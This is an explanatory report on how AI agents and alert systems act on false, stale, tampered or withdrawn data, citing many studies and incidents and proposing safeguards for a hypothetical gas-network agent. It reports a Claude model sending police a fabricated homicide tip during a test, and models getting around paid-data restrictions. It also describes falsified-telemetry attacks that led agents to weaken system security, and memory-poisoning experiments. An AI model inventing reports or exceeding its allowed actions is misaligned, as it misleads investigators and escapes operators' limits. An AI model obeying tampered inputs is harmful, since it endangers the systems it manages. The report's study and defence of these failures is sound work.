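The waves of a tsunami are often tens of minutes apart, so a calm spell can make it seem over. The cost-loss rule shows why officials should wait longer than seems natural to end the warning. Suppose that evacuating a town costs 100 units, keeping people away costs another 5 for each hour, and a dangerous wave costs 10,000 if it hits while they are at home. The evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of such a wave is above 1 per cent (100/10,000). Once people have left, keeping them away for another hour is worthwhile if the chance of a dangerous wave in that hour is above 0.05 per cent (5/10,000). Officials therefore need much stronger evidence of safety to end a warning than to decide against issuing one.

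The same caution would have been misplaced in Hawaii. Staff there knew that no detection had prompted their message, and Pacific Command could tell them at once that there was no missile, whereas Chile's officials had to judge what the sea would do next. A sender should withdraw a warning issued through a clerical mistake as soon as it has confirmed that there is no real threat, but it should wait for measurements if the danger was real and it believes the danger has passed.

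### Undoing and compensating

Withdrawing a warning does not reverse what people and machines have already done in response to it. *Remediation*, Vanlightly's essay on repairing the mistakes of AI agents, gives the example of an email to the wrong person, which nobody can unsend once the recipient has read it. Undoing an action restores the earlier state, while compensating for it means taking a new action that makes up for some of the harm. The table applies this distinction to an agent that has acted on a false flood warning.

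| Action | After the withdrawal | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Held a lorry at the depot | Undo: release it | A late delivery |
| Changed the delivery plan | Undo: restore the saved version | Trips already made under the new plan |
| Cancelled a supplier's order | Undo if the supplier still has the goods; otherwise buy elsewhere | A delay, perhaps a higher price |
| Told customers the depot had flooded | Compensate: send a correction | Customers who have gone elsewhere |
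| Destroyed stock as contaminated | Compensate: pay the owner | The loss of the stock |

The third row changes with time. An agent may be able to reinstate the order ten minutes later but not the next day, after the supplier has sold the goods to someone else. Any delay in the correction can therefore leave the agent able only to compensate for an action it could have undone earlier. Some harm can be neither undone nor compensated for. Hawaii's agency offered counselling to its own warning staff, which may have helped them recover but could not undo what they went through that morning.

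Undoing an action also depends on preparation. Vanlightly recommends methods databases already use, such as logging each operation before carrying it out, keeping old versions of data, and correcting a mistaken entry by adding a new one instead of overwriting it. Vanlightly doubts that an agent with a false picture of the world is fit to repair the damage, and suggests that people or separate software may have to do it.

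Whoever makes the repairs has to know which actions depended on the false warning, so the agent should store, with each action, the identifier and version of every message it relied on. Suppose an agent closes a depot because of a flood alert and a high reading from a river gauge, and the sender then cancels the alert. If the agent logged only "closed because of flooding", nobody can tell whether the depot should reopen. If it logged both sources, it can check whether the gauge reading alone justifies the closure. The agent also needs to know where any other source got its information. A local news report of the flood may be based entirely on the cancelled alert, just as the "PACOM confirms" banner was based on sirens that a phone alert had set off.

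The same applies to messages the agent has sent, whose recipients will need their own withdrawal, and to notes it has written for later use. If a note says "road flooded" without the alert's identifier, software that processes the cancellation will not find the note, and the agent may close the depot again the next morning.

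## What software and AI agents have done with bad data

On 21 June 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. The report came from Quakebot, a program the newspaper used to turn USGS notices into short articles. USGS had sent out a revised record of the old earthquake with the date 2025. Quakebot selected earthquakes by magnitude, and this one was easily large enough. It did not compare the date in the notice with the current date, which would have revealed the error.

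Graff reports that in 2023 the MyShake app woke users at 3:19 a.m. with a test alert they were expecting at 10:19 a.m. A spokesman blamed a time-zone mix-up, which fits the times, since 10:19 in Universal Time was 3:19 in California.

On 6 February 2018, AccuWeather's app sent people along the US East Coast a tsunami warning based on a routine test message from the National Tsunami Warning Center. AccuWeather said that its software read the codes in each message and that these codes were for a real warning, although the text contained the word "test". The National Weather Service said it had investigated and found the message correctly coded as a test. On either account, part of the message identified it as a test, so the app would not have sent the warning if its software had held back any message marked as a test in either the codes or the text.

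Software can also act on a forged message. On 23 April 2013 intruders used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story. Many traders blamed programs that scan news for alarming words and sell automatically, though it is unclear how much of the selling was automatic. Checking that the account was genuine would not have helped such a program, because the intruders had posted from the agency's real account. Waiting for a second news organisation to confirm the report would have exposed the hoax, but a program that waited would have sold later than its competitors if the news had been true.

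### Explicit errors and plausible ones

A language model reads the whole message, so an agent might notice the word "test" or a date in the future even if no programmer had thought to check for it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice when a tool goes wrong. Six models from three families attempted 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel, managing files and trading shares. Most of the 1,920 trials included one deliberate fault. In some, the tool call failed with an explicit error because the tool had timed out, no longer existed or had a renamed parameter. In others, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing.

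Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, but wrong values in only 58.8 per cent. Even the lower figure overstates how often they recognised bad data, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. If they raised false alarms at that rate whatever the tool returned, they recognised about 44 per cent of the wrong values: (0.588 − 0.268)/(1 − 0.268).

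Complaints this frequent also make a poor alarm. Suppose that one tool result in a hundred is wrong without any error message. By Bayes' rule, the share of complaints that concern a wrong value is

(0.01 × 0.588) / (0.01 × 0.588 + 0.99 × 0.268) ≈ 2 per cent.

An employee who had to look into every complaint would find a real fault about once in fifty attempts, and would probably stop looking.

Each of the three model families included one model that reasons at length before acting and one that does not. The reasoning models recovered from the fault about as often as the others, although they noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next step 10.4 points more often. Three pairs are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, especially because one of the models sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

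Telling one pair of models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected made no difference either. In Kraishan's test, their detection of wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent with the instruction. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues found that a short disclaimer did help, but its models were judging a single result on request, while Kraishan's had to notice the fault in the middle of a longer task. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tested a prompt that warned three other models about faulty tools. Their average success rates rose by one to six percentage points, from starting rates of between 22 and 27 per cent.

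The wrong values did little lasting damage to Kraishan's simulated environments. After a wrong value, 60.4 per cent of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, close to the 63.3 per cent rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. But the faults changed only what the agent read, so they were more likely to affect what it told the user. The detection figures rely on a language model's judgement of whether each agent's written reply showed that it had noticed the fault, so an agent that noticed but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

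### Reporting a number despite a warning

Agents can receive wrong values from a feed that is neither broken nor under attack. They get much of their data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program query another. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) describes a commercial API that filters people by seniority and company size. A search for vice-presidents with the company size written as "51,200" returned 28,417 results. With a hyphen instead of the comma, it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned no results. The API returned the standard success code for every search.

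In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tried plausible mistakes like these on 15 public research APIs. Eleven failed silently in at least one way, and the worst count was 691 times too large. They then built a catalogue of 400 records and asked agents how many matched two or three conditions, while the server misapplied the request without reporting an error. Seven models with publicly available weights gave a wrong number in 74.0 per cent of these runs.

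A reply of this kind gives no sign of the fault, so the agent has to detect it through further queries. It can do this without a second source and without knowing the right answer. Suppose 120 records date from 2020, and the agent asks how many of them concern humans and then how many don't. The two counts must add up to 120. If the server ignores the condition about humans, both queries return 120 and the total is 240.

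A separate model then judged each result, in some cases with the outcome of this check and in others without it. In some runs, the agent received the verdict as advice. In others, the harness (the ordinary code that runs the agent's tool calls) blocked any result the judge rejected. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers under silent faults.

| | Verdict as advice | Verdict enforced |
|---|---|---|
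| Judge without the check | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Judge with the check | 71.2 | 6.1 |

With the check, the judge flagged 82.4 per cent of faulty runs. When the judge could only advise, agents still reported the number in 77.4 per cent of the runs it flagged. The researchers also tested a plain warning that the check had failed. Agents still gave the number after this warning, though their stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 on fault-free runs, and 40 per cent of their wrong answers mentioned the warning.

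One reason was that the prompt offered no alternative. When the prompt allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1 to 18.2 per cent, although the figure for individual models ranged from 0 to 59 per cent. Allowing that answer without evidence from the check made almost no difference.

Withholding the suspect number was more dependable. It cut wrong answers to 1.7 per cent on average, and to at most 4 per cent for any model, without reducing accuracy on fault-free tasks. Three stronger models, versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, also needed this safeguard in the test. Their wrong answers fell from 70.2 to 0.5 per cent when the number was withheld.

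The safeguard prevented wrong answers mainly by leaving tasks unanswered. When a quarter of the tasks had faults, agents with the safeguard answered 67 per cent of the tasks and got 3.3 per cent of those answers wrong, compared with 24.6 per cent without it. The safeguard was less effective against faults it was not designed for, where the harness alone cut wrong answers from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent. The method suits counts from a catalogue because they have to add up, but an earthquake magnitude or a news report can seldom be checked as exactly.

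### Preferring a tool to a correct answer

The agents counting catalogue records could not have known the right number without the tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) included questions that models could answer on their own. They altered the results that 14 models received from three tools: a web search, a second AI model that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic. The table shows how often agents put plausible false content into their final answers.

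| Tool | All questions | Questions the model answered correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| AI summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents adopted false search results even about facts that cannot change. Preferring a search result to memory is often sensible, because facts change after a model's training ends, but that does not explain these errors. Without a search tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading altered search results, several named Albert II, a monkey that reached space but not orbit. When the altered results gave answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" for Germany's chancellor, agents adopted them in 12.6 per cent of search runs. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted plausible false search results about half the time.

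Many agents passed on a result they had questioned. When two Qwen models gave a false arithmetic result, they had mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning in 88 to 96 per cent of cases and the correct value in 64 to 73 per cent. Only 4.2 per cent of final answers with false search or arithmetic results included a warning to the user. The volunteers in Skitka's flight experiment made a similar mistake when they followed a computer aid even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

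Six of the models adopted 40.2 per cent of false arithmetic results when these came from the tool, but only 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same results. The two situations also differed in other ways, including which tools the agent could use, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap was due to trust in the tool.

Instructions and labels made agents slightly less likely to adopt false tool results. Telling agents to use further tool calls to investigate conflicts reduced adoption from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent for arithmetic, but only from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent for search. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge worked slightly better for search and summaries, but also made them less accurate when the tools returned correct results. Labelling a search result as unreliable reduced adoption to 70.3 per cent. Further training against false search results reduced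 adoption by less than five points at best, and some training methods increased it.

The models may contain more information about the fault than they use. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models to tell correct arithmetic results from false ones. The classifiers' areas under the ROC curve were at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Altering the models' internal activity to make them more sceptical reduced adoption, but the strongest setting also reduced accuracy when the tool was right.

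### Data that used to be correct

In a small test in *TRAP* (2026), an agent received an old result left over from another task. The agent acted on very old data in all ten trials when nothing showed the data's age, and in six of ten when fields showed its age and version. A gap this large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so the test is only weak evidence that such fields help. The fields made no difference when the data was moderately old.

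Business agents often read stored copies of data that keeps changing at the source. *ChurnBench* (2026) found that the risk of a stale answer depends on how often the system refreshes its copy and how fast the data changes, and not on when the copy was first made. If an entry changes at random times at an average rate *λ*, and the system refreshes it every *T* hours, the chance that it is out of date at a random moment is

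1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*))/(*λT*).

If each entry in a list of road closures changes every six hours on average, an hourly refresh leaves about 8 per cent of entries out of date at any moment, and a daily refresh leaves about 75 per cent out of date. An agent that plans routes from the daily list would usually be working from old information, even if every entry was correct when copied. Many tests of agents cannot reveal this problem because they use fixed data that never goes out of date.

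### Falsified records of a computer system

Tampered data is a harder problem because whoever alters it can adapt to the agent's checks. Some companies use AI agents to diagnose and repair faults in computer systems by reading telemetry, the records of a system's activity and performance. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* whether falsified telemetry could lead such agents to make a system less secure.

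The tests covered two designs of agent, each running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in three simulated applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. The harmful repairs were adding an untrusted source of software, going back to a version with known security flaws, and weakening a security setting. Across 180 trials, agents proposed or carried out the harmful repair about 90 per cent of the time. The average was 82 per cent even in the hotel service, which was the hardest to attack.

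GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat better than GPT-4o, but one agent design running on it still failed in 82.2 per cent of trials. Both models are now far behind the strongest available, so the results may overstate the danger for a current agent. But without a safeguard, the stronger models that Dip and colleagues tested did little better than the others, which is a reason for caution about that inference.

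For comparison, the researchers tried ten standard attacks, which are texts that attempt to give an agent new instructions. None succeeded, and in about 54 per cent of those runs the agent recognised the records as malicious. A company that tested its agent only with well-known attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

A person who reviews the agent's proposals may not catch the error either. Agents' false diagnoses often included accurate details about the system, such as the exact version of its server software. A reviewer who checked those details would find them correct and might be more likely to approve the rest.

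The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, replaces the contents of fields that outsiders can influence with neutral labels before the agent reads the data. Engineers use an automated tool to find these fields. The agent can still see that a login failed and that the same user failed twice, but not what the user typed. When the researchers repeated the attacks with this defence, none succeeded, and the agents diagnosed ordinary faults about as well as before.

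This defence works because telemetry has a predictable format and agents seldom need the outsiders' text to find a fault. It would not suit an agent that follows the news, because that agent has to read what outsiders write. It also does not protect an agent if someone has compromised a trusted source. The researchers got their perfect result against an attack they had designed, and an attacker who had studied the defence might find a field it missed.

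*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests checking whether different kinds of telemetry agree, but warns that related sources can agree and still be wrong. A system's error log and performance figures may come from the same software, so one fault could corrupt both. A single communications fault similarly corrupted data from three of the five stations behind ShakeAlert's false alert in December 2025.

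### Errors that spread between agents

A tool can itself be an AI agent, like the document summariser in Yang and colleagues' experiment. They also set a more realistic task, in which agents answered questions about long documents with the help of another agent's reports and adopted 94.7 per cent of the false claims in them. In another test, agents had to get a fact from one tool and pass it to a second tool for a calculation. Mean accuracy was above 98 per cent when both tools were right and between 20 and 26 per cent when both were wrong.

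When several agents share their work, an agent's false claim can come back to it from the others and look like confirmation. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines a false consensus as the share of agents that have adopted a false claim staying above a set threshold for several rounds. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) argues that agents can turn one mistake into the group's agreed view by repeating and endorsing one another's claims. Dense connections between agents speed this up, but they also help correct information spread.

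The arithmetic of a majority vote among agents is like that of a sensor quorum. Suppose that 5 per cent of reports are false, and that five agents each independently adopt a false report 40 per cent of the time. If they all read the same report and it is false, at least three adopt it in 32 per cent of cases, so 1.6 per cent of all decisions are wrong. If each agent reads a separate report with independent errors, about 0.008 per cent of decisions are wrong, even if every false report contains the same error. In this example, sharing one source makes a wrong decision about 200 times as likely.

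How far an error travels also depends on where it starts. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models a group of agents by measuring how each one responds to wrong information and combining those responses along the connections between them. The predicted damage depends on those connections, which agent receives the error first and which agent gives the final answer. An error can decide the outcome if it enters a report that everybody reads, but it does little harm if nobody uses the work of the agent that receives it.

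In principle, a group of agents could also catch errors that one agent would miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 recorded failures of multi-agent systems. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that agents could have used to prevent the failure, but none did. Agents detected a fault in about a third of the runs but never removed the wrong information it had produced. The sample cannot show how often detection works, because it contains only failures and leaves out any run in which agents found and repaired an error.

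### Errors that stay in memory

Many agents keep notes for later use, and a false note can outlast the feed that caused it. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of an agent that used one medium-sized Qwen model. At the end of the dialogue, 80 per cent of the altered facts were still in memory. The alterations raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97 per cent of the wrong answers quoted the altered note. An altered fact raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when other notes or stored images did.

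New observations do not reliably remove old errors. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's notes placed it in a bathroom with a metal pot containing an unknown substance, when it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The next update corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. Later the room became wrong again, and the claim about the pot grew vague and disappeared without being corrected. A single check could therefore have found the room correct shortly before the error returned.

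An agent can also create new support for its own mistake. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule inferred from past tasks can influence the next task, and the results then lead the agent to store the rule again. Deleting the original rule may leave later versions of it in place. The proposed remedy is to keep records of past tasks, work out a rule for each new task and discard it afterwards.

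*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) compared two ways of stopping an error that had spread over several turns of a conversation. Repairing the memory helped more than repairing the later questions the error had affected, and doing both removed almost all of the remaining effect.

### From the laboratory to live feeds

Researchers chose how often errors occurred in these experiments, so the results show what agents do with bad data but not how often they receive it in ordinary use. Dip and colleagues came closest to measuring that frequency. They tested real APIs and found that 11 of 15 can fail silently after a plausible mistake, but they did not measure how often working agents make such mistakes. To predict the number of wrong actions a year, an operator needs to know both how often agents receive bad data and how often they act wrongly on it.

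The three largest experiments mostly measured what agents reported, and a wrong count in a report does harm only if somebody relies on it. When a wrong reading leads directly to an action, it may do harm at once, as when Japan's false earthquake warning cut power to the Shinkansen. Pasquini and colleagues tested agents' decisions to change a system, but in simulated applications with no customers. None of these four studies connected an agent to a public warning feed, or tested whether an agent would undo its actions after being told that the data had been withdrawn.

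Kraishan, Dip and Yang did not give their tasks to people, so we can't tell from their results whether an agent is worse than the employee it might replace. A busy employee might also copy a count that was 691 times too large, though perhaps not after working out that it was wrong.

### A false cancellation and a false tip

Incidents outside the laboratory show what happens in real use, but usually with much less detail about the cause. On 29 July 2025, while tsunami alerts were in force after the Kamchatka earthquake, the chatbot Grok told users of the social network X that the alerts had been cancelled. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes the error but does not estimate how many people saw it or acted on it.

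It is unclear why Grok gave this answer. Alerts that night differed between coasts and changed several times, and Grok may have repeated a genuine cancellation meant for another place or an earlier earthquake. Beaty reports that AI-generated videos of enormous waves appeared on social media within minutes, and that many drew millions of views. A chatbot that relied on popular posts could have found these fakes more easily than the current official message.

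A chatbot that only answers questions can still lead people back to the shore by wrongly telling them that a tsunami threat is over, even when every official message is correct. Chile's navy gave the same false reassurance in 2010 when it cancelled its tsunami warning too early.

An agent can also put false data into a feed that other people use. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It was in an automated test that required it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

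Anthropic's instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, personal details and destructive submissions, but they did not forbid the model to send forms altogether. A false tip to a murder inquiry could reasonably count as destructive, but the model had to decide that for itself. A technical block on sending any form would not have depended on the model's judgement.

A tip line is an upstream data feed for detectives, and a fluent false tip is harder to recognise than an impossible magnitude. The false tip Claude submitted did no known harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. It is unclear why the tip was marked as spam, so relying on the filter to catch the next one would be unwise.

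The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A single false entry in a database can go unnoticed until someone checks the agent's own records, whereas a false earthquake alert is soon discovered because millions of people receive it and feel no shaking.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including sending sensitive forms by mistake, running commands on outside servers through a software flaw, and getting around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact, but it was assessing its own model and there may be cases it has not found. The company notified the government agencies involved, began changing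 its training, and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

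## Safeguards for agents that act without review

Suppose an AI agent runs the gas network of a small city in Nevada. The network has 60,000 customers in 30 districts, each with two seismometers and a valve that the agent can close remotely. At 8:07 one morning, the agent receives an alert like the false one of December 2025. The alert reports a magnitude 5.9 earthquake and forecasts that moderate shaking (intensity V) will reach the city in seven seconds.

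Closing a gas valve takes seconds, but restoring the supply can take days because a qualified person has to enter each building and check for leaks and blocked vents. The California Seismic Safety Commission's *Improving Natural Gas Safety in Earthquakes* (2002) states that the process is the same whether or not the shutoff was needed. After two large California earthquakes, utilities restored service to at most 10,000 to 20,000 customers a day, even with outside help.

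The costs below are assumptions. The last column applies the cost-loss rule to the chance of very strong shaking (intensity VII or more).

| Action | Cost | Loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put crews on standby | $2,000 | $200,000 | 1% |
| Send crews to inspect | $20,000 | $400,000 | 5% |
| Message customers | $50,000 | $500,000 | 10% |
| Close one district, with 2,000 reconnections at $150 each | $300,000 | $3 million | 10% |

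Under a naive policy, the agent treats the alert as an earthquake. It closes all 30 valves, messages everyone and sends out the crews, at a cost of $9.07 million. Reconnecting the customers takes six days, at 10,000 customers a day, even if the alert is cancelled.

### Age, range and provenance

The agent should use a reading only if it passes four tests:

- its status is live, not test or exercise;
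- its age is between zero and a set limit;
- its value is physically possible;
- its signature matches the sender.

The lower limit on age rejects readings dated in the future. It would have stopped Quakebot's report of the 1925 earthquake, because the data gave the earthquake a future date. The agent should treat a rejected reading as missing and not reuse the last good value.

Gao, Gorskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Data Facts*, attached an expiry time and a checksum to data that agents exchange. Wrong decisions caused by stale data fell from 37.6 to 8.8 per cent, and looking up the extra information took about a quarter of a second. The remaining errors came from data that had changed before it expired. The checksum caught every corruption the researchers introduced but, like NORAD's, would miss an error made before the sender calculated the checksum.

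Ordinary code should run these tests, because a model may overlook or misreport the facts they depend on. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the data system should supply such facts, including which version of a record the agent read. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software that blocks an action if the record has changed since the agent read it. When the software relied on the version number the model gave, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe changes, compared with none when the software kept its own record of the number.

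That check was safe but wasteful, since it also blocked 80 per cent of actions after harmless changes. Checking the conditions that made the action safe blocked none of those actions, but it missed all five hazards that its designers had not listed. A developer therefore has to choose between stopping agents needlessly and missing unlisted hazards.

The Nevada alert would pass all four tests. It was live, seconds old and plausible, and it came from USGS.

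### Independent sources

Before an agent treats matching reports as confirmation, it should trace each report to its origin and count each origin once. In the gas example, a phone alert, a MyShake notification and a television report all come from ShakeAlert, so they count as one source. The city's own seismometers count as a second source only if they do not share ShakeAlert's data links.

Language models do not reliably distinguish copies of a report from independent confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models with false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6 per cent of the claims after one report and 71 per cent after three identical reports from different outlets. A note that the copies had a single source did not significantly change how often Llama accepted the claims, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected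 every claim that carried the note.

Removing detected copies before they reached the model worked better. Without this filter, another small model, phi4, accepted 57 to 67 per cent of false claims inserted among real news articles. When the filter kept only one report from each chain of copies, phi4 accepted 9 per cent of copied claims and 14 per cent of reworded ones. However, phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama 10 points fewer. The filter fails when sources tell the same lie without copying each other.

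For sources that are only partly dependent, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a discount that makes *m* sources worth

*m* / [1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)]

independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Five reports with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1. The hard part is estimating *ρ*, because a fault that links the sources may never have occurred before.

A second review adds little protection when it relies on the same evidence as the first. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read one shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge reviewed the original material.

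### A threshold for each action

A forecast of intensity V implies about a 2.3 per cent chance of intensity VII or more. False alerts from ShakeAlert are so rare that they barely change this figure. That risk is high enough to put crews on standby, but too low to justify closing a valve or messaging customers, even if the agent knows the earthquake is real.

The agent can also check further before deciding. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a check is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the agent's map shows that a branch line feeds an empty warehouse, with a 10 per cent chance that the map is wrong. Leaving the line open costs $100, and a check gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. By the paper's formulas, if a mistaken closure would cost less than about $147, the agent should close the line whatever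 the check finds, so checking is pointless. Above about $17,200, it should leave the line open even if the check confirms the map, because the remaining risk is too high.

Their system, AMV-Guard, applies this reasoning to the stored facts behind each action. In simulated tasks, none of the actions it allowed was harmful by their main measure, compared with 67 per cent when the agent always proceeded. Checking cost a third less than under a fixed policy. But the system let only 44 per cent of proposed actions go ahead, and by a broader measure, harm still occurred in 7 per cent of cases. The method also needs realistic costs and probabilities. An operator who entered $30 million for the fire damage in the gas example would lower the threshold for closing a valve to 1 per cent, and the agent would close every valve on the alert alone.

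### A reversible step and a named observation

When the evidence is too weak to justify drastic action, the agent can take a step that is easy to undo and state in advance which observation will confirm or cancel the alarm.

In the gas network, the agent could respond to an alert by arming the valves for ten minutes. While a valve is armed, its controller closes it if both seismometers in the district record very strong shaking for one second. At other times the controller requires five seconds of shaking, so that a passing lorry cannot cut off 2,000 customers. The alert therefore speeds up closure but cannot close a valve by itself. If a seismometer stops reporting, the controller uses one from a neighbouring district, and the agent treats the readings as missing rather than assuming the ground is still.

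Waiting for the seismometers would make sense even if the forecast were intensity VII, when the chance of very strong shaking would be about one in two. Under the rule for choosing between acting and waiting, the agent should wait unless the delay would add more than 10 per cent of the fire damage. A few seconds should add much less, because gas needs time to leak and reach a flame.

Reversibility is easy to misjudge. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Closing a valve fails the second condition if technicians then have to visit every building, even when the agent's list of tools includes both "open valve" and "close valve".

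They also tested several ways of undoing an action. Restoring a saved file brought back the old contents but erased work that someone else had added later. A three-way merge kept both when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for someone to settle.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may take only reversible steps on its own, such as ending a login session. It first simulates each step on a copy of the network and attaches a script to undo it. Ways to undo an agent's changes are unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term memory, found them in only 27 of 435 works.

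### Limits on rate and size

The harm an error can do before anyone notices is at most the number of actions the agent can take per minute, times the minutes until discovery, times the cost of each action. If the agent had been limited to closing one district every ten minutes without local confirmation, it would have closed four in the 38 minutes before USGS announced the Nevada cancellation, at a cost of $1.2 million instead of $9 million.

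A limit also slows the agent in a real disaster, so valves whose own seismometers detect strong shaking should be exempt. If several agents each have their own limit, they can still do too much together, so the software that controls the valves should enforce one limit for all of them.

Limiting how much an action can affect works in a similar way. In *L3M* (2026), a framework for running agents, the file-writing tool can change files only inside the agent's own folders. Tokyo's gas company has divided its low-pressure network into more than 300 blocks so that it can cut off gas to a damaged area and keep supplying the rest, according to JST's *Preparing for major earthquakes that threaten the capital* (2026).

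### Withdrawals and the decisions that relied on them

The agent should subscribe to cancellations as well as alerts, and use its log to reconsider every action, message and note that relied on a withdrawn alert.

News that changes a decision may not mention the original alert. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses a restaurant for 20:30. The grid operator later announces a power cut at a substation that supplies the restaurant's district, but the notice does not mention the restaurant.

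One proposed remedy is a ledger of open decisions, each listed with a few conditions that would overturn it. In tests with invented news, these conditions matched 92 per cent of the decisive notices and produced 20 misleading matches. Searching all the background facts found every decisive notice but produced 89 misleading matches. More news did not always help, because some models abandoned sound decisions over a disruption that would end before it mattered.

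An agent still needs this follow-up even if its data was fresh when it made the decision, because the facts can change afterwards. If a fact changes at random at an average rate *λ*, the chance that it still holds after a delay *t* is at most e^(−*λt*). If a road's status changes every six hours on average, a route planned three hours ahead has at most a 61 per cent chance of still being correct.

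### Replaying old failures

Developers should rerun the agent on recorded failures after every update to its model, instructions or tools. For the gas agent, these should include the Nevada alert, the same alert with a broken seismometer, an exercise message and a late cancellation. The tests should also include data from real earthquakes in which the agent must close valves.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent's run, changes one tool response, and replays the same fault after the developer has tried a fix. Of its 120 test cases, the best of five agents passed 105 and the worst passed 77. For the weakest agent, retrying after a timeout raised the success rate from as low as 30 per cent to 100 per cent. No fix helped much with stale data, which that agent handled correctly in only three or four cases out of ten.

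A model may answer differently each time, so one successful replay proves little. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 5 per cent of runs, developers need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Repeated runs make testing slower and more expensive, and they still reveal only the kinds of failure that someone has recorded or imagined. AgentCheck also injects only one fault at a time, while ShakeAlert's false alert needed several.

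### The false alert and a real earthquake

In the real earthquake, suppose that the first message is identical but that very strong shaking hits six districts.

| Time | False alert | Real earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Message passes the checks; agent arms valves and puts crews on standby | The same |
| 7 to 30 seconds | All 60 seismometers report no shaking | Six valves close on their own seismometers' readings |
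| 1 minute | Agent sends no messages and keeps valves armed | Agent sends crews and messages customers |
| 10 minutes | Agent disarms valves and stands crews down | Agent keeps valves armed for aftershocks |
| 38 minutes | Cancellation arrives; agent marks the alert as false | No cancellation; crews continue inspections |

The next table compares the costs, assuming that the naive policy prevents all the fire damage and that waiting for the seismometers prevents 99 per cent of it.

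| | No action | Naive policy | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alert | $0 | $9.07 million | $2,000 |
| Real earthquake, no very strong shaking | $0 | $9.07 million | $2,000 |
| Real earthquake, six districts hit | $18 million | $9.07 million | $2.05 million |

The middle row matters most. At a forecast of intensity V, about 43 in 44 real earthquakes would bring no very strong shaking, yet the naive policy would cut off the whole city each time. False alerts are rare compared with these cutoffs.

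In the damaging earthquake, the naive policy would cost less than the rules only if waiting allowed about 40 per cent of the fire damage to occur. Faulty equipment is a more likely problem. If each valve had a 5 per cent chance of failing to close, the expected fire damage would rise by $900,000. The rules would still cost less than the naive policy, but regular tests of the valves and seismometers would be worth paying for.

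### Where the comparison with warning systems breaks down

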